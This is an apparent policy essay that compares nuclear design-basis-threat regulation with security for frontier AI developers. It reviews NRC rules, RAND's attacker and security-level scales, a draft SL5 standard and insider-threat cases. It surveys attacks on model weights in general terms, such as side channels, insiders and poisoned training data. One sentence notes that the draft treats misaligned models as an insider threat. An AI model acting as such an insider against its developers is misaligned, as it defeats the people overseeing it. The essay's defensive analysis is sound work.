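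These reasons are persuasive about missiles but don't apply to the steel shields that most commenters wanted, which require no military weapons and no decision about whether to shoot anyone. The NRC therefore needed its separate argument that measures to limit damage were enough. Its engineers had studied a limited number of plants and found that an impact was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. The NRC said that staff would have time to act even if there were a release. The case against shields depends on those studies, and outsiders could read only a summary of them.

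Commenters also suspected that the NRC was using "reasonably" to mean "affordably". The law bars the agency from considering cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but not when it adds extra measures. The agency had treated the vehicle-bomb rule of 1994 as an extra measure, so it could weigh costs and benefits. In 2007 it treated the revised DBT as part of adequate protection. The NRC said it had based the adversary on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards.

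Public Citizen, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the State of New York took the NRC to court, with California supporting them. On July 24, 2009, the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for the NRC, with Judge Sidney Thomas dissenting in part. The judges accepted that security forces cannot be expected to meet every threat, Courthouse News reported, and held that the law does not require plants to guard against "each and every" attack.

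The court decided whether the NRC was allowed to leave out aircraft, not whether it should have. As Hall wrote, a court applying this standard may not substitute its judgment for the agency's. It examines whether the agency considered the important issues and gave a plausible explanation. A more demanding DBT might also have passed this review.

Meanwhile, the NRC sought more protection without changing the DBT. In February 2009 it announced a final rule that required applicants for new reactors to assess how well their designs could avoid or limit the effects of an airliner's impact, which it still classed as beyond the design basis. This is a sensible compromise for an unbuilt plant, because moving or thickening a wall is much cheaper before construction.

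### How the industry affected the adversary

The best public evidence on whether cost influenced the DBT is *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examines how the NRC revised the DBT in April 2003. It was published a year before the public rule and left some details for a classified version.

GAO found the process generally logical and well defined. Trained analysts followed terrorist activity around the world and used a screening tool to judge which abilities belonged in the DBT. The number of attackers in the DBT generally matched the analysts' recommendation. That number was based partly on the size of terrorist cells and partly on the NRC's view that several cells, like those on September 11, would not necessarily all attack the same plant.

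The analysts showed a draft to the nuclear industry and others, and the industry objected to some of the weapons in it. It considered some of the attackers' proposed abilities either prohibitively expensive to defend against or typical of an enemy of the United States, and therefore the government's responsibility. After meeting with the industry, the analysts dropped certain weapons from their recommendations. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts did this because of further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because of the objections.

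GAO concluded that the process "created the appearance" of changes based on what the industry found reasonable and feasible. It did not establish that the officials were wrong about their own motives. The finding is limited but serious. The details of the threat description are secret, so the public had to trust the judgment of analysts who had been collecting complaints from the companies that would pay for the security.

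The commissioners then removed two more weapons, which the analysts had concluded attackers could plausibly use against an American plant. GAO accepted that commissioners may decide what private guards can reasonably face, but objected that they had no explicit criteria for doing so. The NRC later refused to define "reasonably" in the 2007 rule, which left this problem unresolved.

Consulting the industry was reasonable, because the companies know what a defence would cost and whether it would interfere with running a reactor. The problem arises when analysts weigh those costs while still deciding what attackers can do. If analysts finish the threat assessment first, and commissioners then remove a weapon for a stated reason, someone with clearance can at least see what changed and who changed it. NRC officials told GAO that they had since separated threat analysis from dealings with the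 industry. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations.

The companies had a lot of money at stake. The Nuclear Energy Institute told GAO that the industry had spent over $1.2 billion on security improvements between September 11, 2001, and June 2004. That averages more than $18 million for each of the 65 plant sites.

### Three agencies, three adversaries

The NRC is one of three American agencies that use some form of DBT for nuclear sites. The Department of Energy (DOE) has one for its nuclear weapons facilities, and the Department of Defense (DOD) has its own approach for the nuclear assets it guards. The agencies draw on much of the same government intelligence, and GAO found that the NRC, which collects none itself, consulted DOE while revising its DBT. Even so, the three agencies require their sites to defeat different adversaries.

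Some of the difference comes from what they protect. The United States had more than 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in the early 2010s, enough for at least 24,000 warheads. Most of it was at DOE sites, and the rest was at DOD and NRC-licensed sites. A thief who stole enough of it might build a bomb, while an attacker at a power reactor could release radiation but would not obtain a weapon.

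Kirkham and Kuperman (2013) argued for applying the same design basis threat (DBT) to every U.S. nuclear site where an attack could be catastrophic, including power reactors and sites with nuclear weapons or large amounts of bomb material. Their paper, *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, was written at the University of Texas at Austin with funding from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They wanted to bring the risk of a successful attack as close to zero as available resources allow.

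Their first complaint was that security varied even between sites with identical or equivalent nuclear assets. This variation is hard to defend, because a terrorist who wants uranium for a bomb has no reason to care which agency runs a site and would presumably prefer the one with weaker security.

Kirkham and Kuperman also argued that the government shouldn't vary the DBT between different kinds of site, because it lacks reliable information about the relative consequences of attacks and about which targets terrorists value most. Experts disagreed about the underlying risk. One scholar they cited put a terrorist group's chance of getting a nuclear weapon far below one in a million, while another in 2008 gave even odds of a nuclear terrorist attack on American soil within ten years.

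The strongest case for varying the DBT rests on consequences, because officials may be unsure how likely an attack is and still know that some attacks would be much worse than others. Kirkham and Kuperman themselves noted that sabotage would do its damage around the plant, whereas terrorists could take a bomb anywhere in the world. They reported an estimate that even a badly made bomb could kill 10,000 people in a financial district, and a better one ten times as many. A government with a limited budget therefore has good reason to put more guards around weapons than around a reactor. The IAEA's method allows separate DBTs for different kinds of site and for theft and sabotage.

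A uniform DBT would also require private companies to defeat attackers they may lack the money or legal powers to fight. Kirkham and Kuperman accepted this, but thought the government should then supply the missing protection. They objected to what they saw as the existing practice of artificially reducing the assumed threat to a level a company could handle.

In the most useful part of the proposal, officials would decide how strong an attack a site must survive before dividing the work between the company and the government. This doesn't depend on treating a reactor and a weapons store alike. If the company could meet only part of the requirement, everyone with access to the DBT could see how much remained for the government to provide. The NRC's test leaves the strongest attackers out of the DBT, which makes it harder to check whether any agency has prepared for them.

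### Who should defend AI companies against states?

This problem is more serious for AI developers because foreign governments are the main worry. A rule like 10 CFR 50.13 would excuse AI companies from defending against those governments.

The NRC's test of what a private force can reasonably defeat would not transfer neatly to AI either. The law bars private guards from owning anti-aircraft missiles, which gives the test a fairly firm limit. Companies protecting computers face fewer legal limits. A developer may isolate its model weights as strictly as it likes, and mainly expense and inconvenience hold it back. A regulator who required only "reasonable" defence would soon be arguing with the company about how much inconvenience is reasonable, with no obvious limit to settle the matter.

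Companies lack some important powers. They can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications or arrest its agents, and they see only the attacks that reach their own systems, if they notice them. A government may learn about an operation while the attackers are still preparing it, and it can investigate a suspected spy in ways that an employer cannot. Fairness is another reason for the government to help if the theft of a model would harm the whole country. The *Siegel* court took a similar view, that the nation shares the risk of enemy attack. Kirkham and Kuperman's proposal suggests how the government could help. Two companies with equally dangerous models would have to withstand the same attacker, and the government would provide whatever protection the smaller one could not.

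Government help has its own drawbacks. The NRC's worry about two sets of staff with different bosses would apply to federal security officers inside an AI company. The officers might also gain access to valuable models and private customer data, so the company and its customers would need protection against misuse of that access.

There are good reasons to leave the main duty with the developer anyway. The air force can intercept a plane long before it reaches a reactor, but a network intruder may not be visible until it is inside the developer's own systems. Only the developer can quickly change who has access to the weights or shut down the machines that hold them. The developer also chose to build the model and profits from it. If its duty excluded attacks by states, it would have a strong incentive to blame a successful theft on a foreign government. The NRC's approach to al-Qaeda avoids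 that problem. A regulator can list the abilities a developer must defeat and hold it to that list, whoever the attacker is.

Leaving an attack out of the DBT is also riskier for model weights than for reactors. The NRC could leave out aircraft attacks partly because operators had ways to cool the fuel and limit a radioactive release after a crash. A developer has few comparable ways to limit the harm after someone has copied its weights.

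Some people doubt that defending against states is worthwhile. A rival government can use distillation or recruit the company's employees instead of stealing the weights, which may lose much of their value when a better model appears. Strict access rules also slow the company's research, even when nobody is attacking.

These doubts are convincing for a model that competitors will match in a few months. They are weaker for a model that could help someone do serious harm, because the thief may not care that a better one has since come out. A defence can also be worth having even if it wouldn't stop the best intelligence service in the world, because it would stop less capable thieves and might force a state to spend more time and take greater risks.

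A government could still decide not to pay for protection against the strongest states. Under the IAEA's 2009 guide, it would at least record that decision as the upper limit of planned protection, so that officials and companies knew which attacks nobody was preparing to stop. Some AI companies' policies already exclude the most capable state attackers, and no public rule makes anyone else responsible for defending against them.

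## Describing the outside attacker

A company that must keep out "foreign intelligence services" still needs to know how many people might attack it, for how long and with how much money. RAND (2024) answered those questions with a scale of operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The scale is now widely used in AI security.

### Five sizes of attack

Each category has an upper limit, which RAND describes in terms of people, time, money and what the attackers already have when they start.

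| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
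| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades, and state resources |

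State resources include legal cover and the power to intercept communications. OC4 and OC5 teams also include people who recruit human sources or carry out physical operations, so they can do things that even a large gang of hackers cannot.

The scale ranks operations, so the same organisation can appear at more than one level. RAND puts a capable hacker group in OC2 when it attacks at random or gives a target low priority. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations that matter most to those nations. An official who wants AI companies to withstand a particular country must therefore also judge how badly that country would want a particular company's model.

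The budgets cover only the operation. RAND warns against judging an attack by its full price, such as the $500,000 someone might pay for a way to break into a web browser, because a state that already has such a tool can reuse it at little extra cost. An OC4 team can therefore do far more with its $10 million than a new criminal group could with the same sum.

OC3 is the least uniform category. It includes criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them because robust defences against each would cost about the same. The defences only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both those against outside groups and those against insiders. OC3 comes close to the composite attacker that the IAEA warns against, but a developer does face both criminal groups and insiders, so it needs both sets of defences. However, a company just short of SL3 might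 be strong against one and weak against the other, and the label wouldn't show which.

### Five levels of protection

Each security level combines a goal with a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures RAND thinks a system would need to reach that goal. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Goal | Main additions in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely to thwart amateur attempts | Standard commercial security products and basic access controls |
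| SL2 | Likely to thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | Good basic practice throughout the company, with weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Likely to thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Tighter access to weights, an insider threat programme and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely to thwart most standard operations by leading institutions | Isolated weight storage, output limits built into hardware and four independent layers |
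| SL5 | Could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers |

SL5 is worded more weakly than SL4. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most of the attacks in question, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. It said that nobody could yet protect a model that interacted with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that developing and installing the critical measures might take about five years.

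RAND offered the benchmarks as advice for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance test. A company could reach the same goal by other means, which makes it hard for an outsider to determine the company's security level. RAND calls such assessments challenging and even controversial.

### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs, and four had previously worked at such companies. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. More than half had therefore worked for the kind of company that would have to pay for the defences. These people know the systems best, but a government using the experts' scores to write a DBT would want to check those scores with people who had no such connection,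 because of what happened when the nuclear industry commented on the NRC's draft.

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, from the literature and the interviews. They fall into nine categories, including software flaws, stolen credentials, weak access controls, supply chains, physical entry and human intelligence. RAND looked for a real case of each attack succeeding. When it found none, it still included the attack if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several testified to non-public cases.

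RAND and the experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance that a single operation succeeds, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. They assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus whatever defence the attack aims to overcome. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them.

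These percentages look more exact than they are. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on drafts and discussed the scores at workshops, but most commented on only a minority of the attacks and were encouraged to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND disregarded claims that evidence disproved, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for attackers who had already carried it out.

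RAND uses the scores to help place safeguards, introducing protection against a particular attack at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1. In a side-channel attack, for example, someone infers secret information from physical traces such as the signals that electronic equipment gives off. The scores for these attacks from OC1 to OC5 are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so protection should begin at SL4. RAND's benchmarks match this. SL4 requires protection against the simplest attacks using leaked signals and SL5 adds more advanced measures, so a company that aims for SL3 can leave out these protections.

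Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how safeguards work together and whether one would still protect the weights if another failed. It also revised the lists after further discussions with experts.

Applying the rule to all 38 attacks shows how the threat grows with the attacker's capability. Ten attacks score above 1 even for amateurs. Another five first do so at OC2 and 14 at OC3, the largest increase. Eight more score above 1 only from OC4, including armed break-ins, planted job candidates and deliberate weaknesses in security products. RAND suggests that many companies may not have considered these eight, because a company that worries only about criminals has no need to.

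The last of the 38, a military takeover, scores above 1 only at OC5. The rule would put protection against it at SL5, but no company can be expected to fight off an army. The nuclear approach handles this case better because officials can classify it as a beyond-design-basis threat and make the government responsible for it.

An attack with a score of 1 also isn't safe to ignore. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed almost 90 percent of the time. The true chance per attempt may be much lower, but the scores don't distinguish between 1 percent and 20 percent. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the overall risk. This matters most for cheap attacks that thousands of people can try.

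### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about what weaker attackers could do. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence and the abilities of states. Side-channel attacks were among the most disputed. These disagreements matter because changing a score by one point can move a safeguard by a whole level. For side-channel attacks, protection would have begun at SL5 if the experts had given OC4 a 1 instead of a 2, and at SL3 if they had given OC3 a 2.

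Experts disagreed even more about the top two security levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough to stop every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, most of the expense of SL4 and SL5 is unnecessary, and if the second is right, nobody can provide the protection that SL5 is meant to guarantee. RAND's benchmarks are a reasonable compromise between these views, but that is weaker evidence than a record of attacks that succeeded or failed.

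The experts also disagreed about specific measures. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some considered this extremely useful, and others considered it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

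Better public evidence would be hard to get. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of states' abilities based only on publicly known attacks would therefore be too low. RAND thought it prudent to allow that its own scores might also be too low, since states probably have methods the experts had never encountered.

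Most of the analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND notes that a company will have a much harder time protecting them if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

The scores describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked seven of the attacks, including all five AI-specific ones, as likely to change very rapidly. Attackers can also now use AI themselves.

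### A draft standard for the strongest attacker

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has made the most detailed public attempt to plan for OC5. It published version 0.1 of its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. Contributors included security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

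The draft describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It takes this description almost word for word from RAND's OC5 and adds what these attackers want.

Its main scenario is a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that by then, a leading model's value will come increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from selling access to customers. Rival states would have strong reasons to acquire such a model or to stop a competitor from having one.

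The company must protect four kinds of asset. The first is "covered models", which the company itself designates because their capabilities pass a threshold. The others are research and software that could help someone build a comparable model, inputs that an attacker could use to corrupt a model, and outputs that someone could use to imitate one. The company must keep all of these secret, unaltered and available for use.

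RAND's 2024 report covered only the theft of weights, so including sabotage is a substantial expansion. A strict limit on outgoing data could stop a thief, who has to get a large file out, without hindering a saboteur, who may need only to get a small change in.

In the talk *Security*, the Task Force's co-lead, Thiergart (2025), explained why sabotage is a concern. If two countries had similar models and both were about to automate AI research, each would have a growing incentive to disrupt the other, because the victim might never catch up after a delay of only weeks or months. This is speculative, since nobody knows how fast such research would advance. But sabotage could be worthwhile even if the delay were temporary, and it could appeal to a state that already had an equally good model and so had no reason to steal one.

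The Task Force wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, and leaves many of SL5's other controls for later versions. This order is sensible because rebuilding a data centre takes much longer than adding a new rule. It also lets companies prepare before everyone agrees that such an attack is likely.

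The goal should still be stated modestly. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's online description of the project, refers to security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors", but RAND's definition requires only a plausible claim to stop most such operations.

### The five security streams

The draft divides the defence into network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security.

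The network would have no connection to outside networks. It could cover several buildings, joined by links with two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the data. Within the network, smaller "weight enclaves" would hold the covered models and run only code that had passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so that even an attacker who beat every other defence would struggle to get the weights out over the network. Anything too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

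The limit would also obstruct legitimate work. Companies may want to train one model across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training might become infeasible, and offer one speculative alternative, in which people carry the updates between sites once a day. They are also unsure whether anyone can adequately protect long-distance links against a state.

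The isolated network is for training, research and use within the company. Protecting a model there is easier than protecting one connected to the internet, which RAND considered infeasible in 2024. But a company that also wanted to sell access to the same model would need another solution.

For physical security, the draft borrows from the US government's construction standards for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier. The room would have shielding against side-channel attacks, no wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes required them. The rules that apply would depend on whether the company was worried mainly about theft or also about sabotage and other threats.

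Machine security concerns the specialised chips that run AI models. Data would reach a chip encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it internally and encrypt anything it sent out. The model could then remain secret even if an attacker controlled the rest of the computer. Current commercial chips don't fully provide this, and their makers generally don't claim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware. New features take years to develop, so AI companies would have to ask for them early.

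Personnel security uses five tiers of vetting and monitoring, with the strictest for people who can enter the most sensitive areas unescorted.

Supply chain security would require companies to inspect hardware for tampering and counterfeit parts. They would also have to keep outside data in a separate area until it passed screening, because someone could plant material in a training dataset to corrupt the model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Their draft treats misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat but leaves specific measures against them for later versions.

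### How this differs from a nuclear DBT

RAND's scale ranks attackers from weakest to strongest, and each category includes all the abilities of the ones below it. A nuclear DBT instead lists attributes that can vary independently, such as willingness to die and knowledge of the plant.

A single scale is easier to use in policy because people who can't discuss the details of network security can still discuss whether a model needs SL3 or SL4. But real attackers aren't always equally capable in every area. A terrorist group might have many fighters but unskilled hackers, and a small team of brilliant hackers might have no one willing to enter a building. RAND therefore tells readers to find the closest category and adjust their defences where their own attacker differs from it.

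The ranking depends heavily on what the attacker wants, as armed attack shows. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3 and gives armed break-ins a score of 1 for that category, while the NRC requires every power reactor to defeat an armed assault by trained attackers. Both positions can be reasonable, because terrorists who shot their way into a data centre would still have to extract the weights, whereas at a reactor they would only need to break the right equipment. But the scores would be a poor guide to the risk of sabotage at a data centre, where attackers would only need to destroy the machines.

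RAND's scores also combine what attackers can do with what they would be willing to do, given the costs and risks. A state with an army could attack an office, so a low score for military takeover must partly reflect the state's reluctance. The IAEA's method is safer because it assesses capability first and intention afterwards. A political crisis could quickly make a state willing to use force, and officials who had recorded the two judgments separately would know to revise the one about intention.

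RAND's scale is far more informative about computer attacks than the public NRC rule. RAND also publishes the kind of figures that the NRC keeps secret, including the number of attackers. It can publish them partly because they describe a general category and not the limit of any particular site's defences. If a regulator required a company to defeat OC4, an attacker would learn roughly how large an operation the company had planned for, but little about where to attack. A regulator could therefore probably publish such broad figures and restrict the details.

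The most important difference is that a DBT requires a site to defeat a particular adversary, while RAND describes several security levels and lets others choose among them. RAND suggests that they consider what the model can do, whether it could threaten national security, and whether people can already get similar capabilities elsewhere. The SL5 draft describes the attacker more specifically, but it still lets each company decide which models need SL5 protection.

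In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. If so, neither could reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government, and both would be failing their legal duty under a DBT set at OC4. RAND's scale alone gives them a low score but imposes no duty to raise it.

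### When the target is an idea

RAND has since applied its scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2024 definitions of OC1 to OC5 and adds five matching insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. The report came out in July 2026, but much of its evidence came from a workshop in May 2025, with ten experts attending in person and ten contributing separately.

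The insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A stolen insight could also improve several generations of models, whereas stolen weights provide only one.

The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the 2024 report, but six are new, including elicitation (drawing information out of an employee in conversation) and risks from former employees. The experts were most concerned about human intelligence. They thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, mainly because those attacks exploit defenders' mistakes.

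This time each expert gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether an attack was feasible and whether a defence could reduce the risk. The researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale and compared the strength of the attack and the defence to find levels that were too weak or too strict. The method makes it clearer how individual opinions produced a score, although 20 people are still a small group.

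The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. At ISL2 this means informally sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments and access lists, and ISL4 separates the compartments with cryptography. At ISL5 nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff would work on protected insights only at approved sites, where some might have to live.

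These restrictions would be especially hard on researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different fields. Experts on both sides generally agreed that strong security was needed and that the restrictions had serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for a particular organisation. Some cybersecurity specialists questioned expensive physical protections such as shielded rooms, while most people from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states.

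A company can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't decide which insights deserve protection, but they give the example of a company that aims for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. That could make sense if attackers were more likely to go after the weights.

The choice of asset also affects which attackers matter. A criminal who steals a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run the model. Using a stolen training method requires data, engineers and much more computing power, although a thief without these could sell the method to a state that has them. A DBT for insights such as training methods might therefore focus on a few rich adversaries and the people who could steal for them, while a DBT for weights would have to consider the many more groups that could use the model themselves.

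## Describing the human insider

Every guarded site has to let some people in, and an attacker who recruits one of them can avoid barriers that would stop an outsider. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) found that insiders had committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances were known. In the other thefts, bulk material had disappeared unnoticed, and they saw every reason to blame insiders for those too. Their evidence covers only discovered thefts, but it is a good reason for a DBT to describe insiders as carefully as outside attackers. Officials have to decide what an insider can reach and knows, and whether several might work together.

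### Insiders in the American rule

The American rule covers insiders who help an outside assault and those who pose a threat on their own. An insider might actively help attackers by letting them in or out, disabling alarms and communications, or joining in the violence, and may also pass on information.

Passive and active insiders call for different defences. A passive insider, such as someone who describes the guards' routine to a friend over dinner, does nothing at the plant that a colleague or camera could notice, so the operator has to rely mostly on choosing staff carefully and limiting what each of them knows. An active insider has to do something on site, which others may notice. An insider willing to use violence may not care about being seen, so the operator needs guards who can respond to one of their own colleagues.

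The NRC explained that the outside attackers could have learned from an insider which equipment to target. An operator therefore can't assume that attackers will be unfamiliar with the plant, even if it trusts all its employees. The rule's cyber attack provision applies to both internal and external adversaries, so it covers an employee who sabotages the plant's computers.

One commenter wanted the NRC to count police officers, National Guard soldiers and other emergency responders as possible insiders. The NRC refused because these responders don't work for the operator, fall outside the NRC's authority, and don't get unescorted access to the protected area. It would treat a terrorist who had infiltrated a police force as an outside attacker using deception. This boundary is workable because the operator can't vet the police but can check who comes through the gate. An AI developer would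 have to draw a similar boundary for people such as the technicians at a data centre that another company runs.

### One insider or several

The number of insiders in the DBT affects the design of almost every internal safeguard. For example, a vault that opens only when two employees work together is secure against one insider acting alone but may offer no protection against two.

Before 2007, the DBT for theft included "a conspiracy between individuals in any position", while the DBT for sabotage described a single insider. Congress and some commenters pressed the NRC to consider several insiders, and in 2007 the NRC stopped describing the insider as one individual. But it also removed the passage on conspiracy from the theft DBT, and it gave no reason for this in its paragraph-by-paragraph comparison of the old and new rules.

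The restricted documents might now require a plant to defeat two colluding employees or only one, and the public text is consistent with either. The NRC addressed a narrower concern, that an operator might prepare only for a passive informant. It said that the attacker chooses whether an insider helps actively or passively, so the operator had to be ready for an active insider.

Bunn and Sagan argue that nuclear security experts take collusion too lightly. They cite a survey of experts from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Most considered a threat from a single insider highly credible, but none said the same of a conspiracy of insiders, and only a few rated one even "somewhat credible". Yet conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the insider crimes in a database that Bunn and Sagan consulted. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest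 nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

The 10 percent figure shows that collusion is too common to dismiss, but it comes from crimes at many kinds of organisation, so it can't show how often nuclear workers collude. Conspirators recruit friends who share their grievances, or the same outsider bribes or threatens both of them. The intuition that collusion must be very rare probably comes from treating each employee's disloyalty as unrelated to everyone else's. On that assumption, if one employee in a thousand would help a thief and the company paired people at random, only about one pair in a million would consist of two willing helpers.

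An operator can't prepare for unlimited collusion, because no internal check would work if the guards, their managers and the security director all took part. Bunn and Sagan instead call for substantial protection against a small group wherever possible. That is a reasonable standard for the most dangerous sites, although someone still has to decide how many people count as a small group.

### Vetting and its limits

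Nuclear operators vet people before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. They also limit where each person can go and require two people for the most sensitive tasks. Bunn and Sagan collected cases of each measure failing, many from outside the nuclear industry.

Vetting can miss someone who is already disloyal. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Vetting is even less useful against someone who becomes disloyal later. In 1992 a longtime employee whose managers trusted him stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian nuclear plant in Podolsk.

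An adversary can also coerce a loyal employee into acting as an insider. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland took the families of two bank managers hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. The bank required two managers to open the vault together, so the robbers coerced both. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. No background check could have predicted this crime, because it did not depend on the managers' characters.

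### Warnings that nobody reported

Observation at work should catch some of what vetting misses, but it depends on colleagues being willing to report one another. Between 2002 and 2008, a labourer who was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda worked at five American nuclear plants. He had unescorted access, though not to the vital areas. According to an NRC report that Bunn and Sagan cite, he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members reported him.

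The US Army had even clearer warnings about Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Hasan had defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years, yet his written evaluations remained positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to transfer to another base and would no longer be his supervisors' responsibility. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force each believed that the other was watching his emails to a foreign extremist.

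In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had already worried a supervisor or colleague, and 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a dismissal or demotion. These figures are of limited help in predicting sabotage because the study started with known saboteurs, whereas a company's staff includes many people who have quarrelled with a boss and will never sabotage anything. Treating them all as suspects would create more of the resentment the company was trying to detect. A better approach, which also costs little, is Bunn and Sagan's recommendation that managers handle complaints fairly, reward good work and deal with bullying bosses, so that fewer employees become angry.

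### What insiders know about the defences

Insiders can observe how safeguards operate in practice. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the building next door kept setting it off, so everyone who worked there knew which day was best for a theft.

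Guards need particular attention for the same reason. In one database, they were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Hiring more guards therefore also adds people who know how to get past the guards. The people who design the protection against insiders also need closer supervision than most.

Bunn and Sagan also criticise the IAEA's definition of an insider because it requires malice. They give the example of a worker at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania who allegedly put a virus into its control system to show that security was poor and to earn a reward for his diligence. Screening for terrorist sympathies would not have found him. The plant has to withstand the virus whatever the motive, so whether such a person belongs in a DBT is mostly a question of wording. Carelessness is different because a careless employee isn't trying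 to get around security. Training and convenient security rules can reduce it without a DBT.

### Staff levels in the SL5 draft

AI companies have similar reasons to worry, since the experts RAND consulted about algorithmic insights were most concerned about human intelligence collection. The most detailed public proposal for AI staff is Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard, which divides employees into five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) by their access to the most capable models and critical infrastructure.

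| Measure | At the lowest level | At the highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the employee and with references |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |
| Obligations | A standard non-disclosure agreement | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after they leave |

Critical operations on these models would require dual authorisation, meaning approval from two people. The most sensitive rooms would also require two-person integrity, so that nobody could be alone there. Both measures help against a single disloyal employee, but neither would be enough against two working together. The draft's threat model lists insiders as a means of attack without specifying how many, which matters because an OC5 attacker could surely try to recruit more than one.

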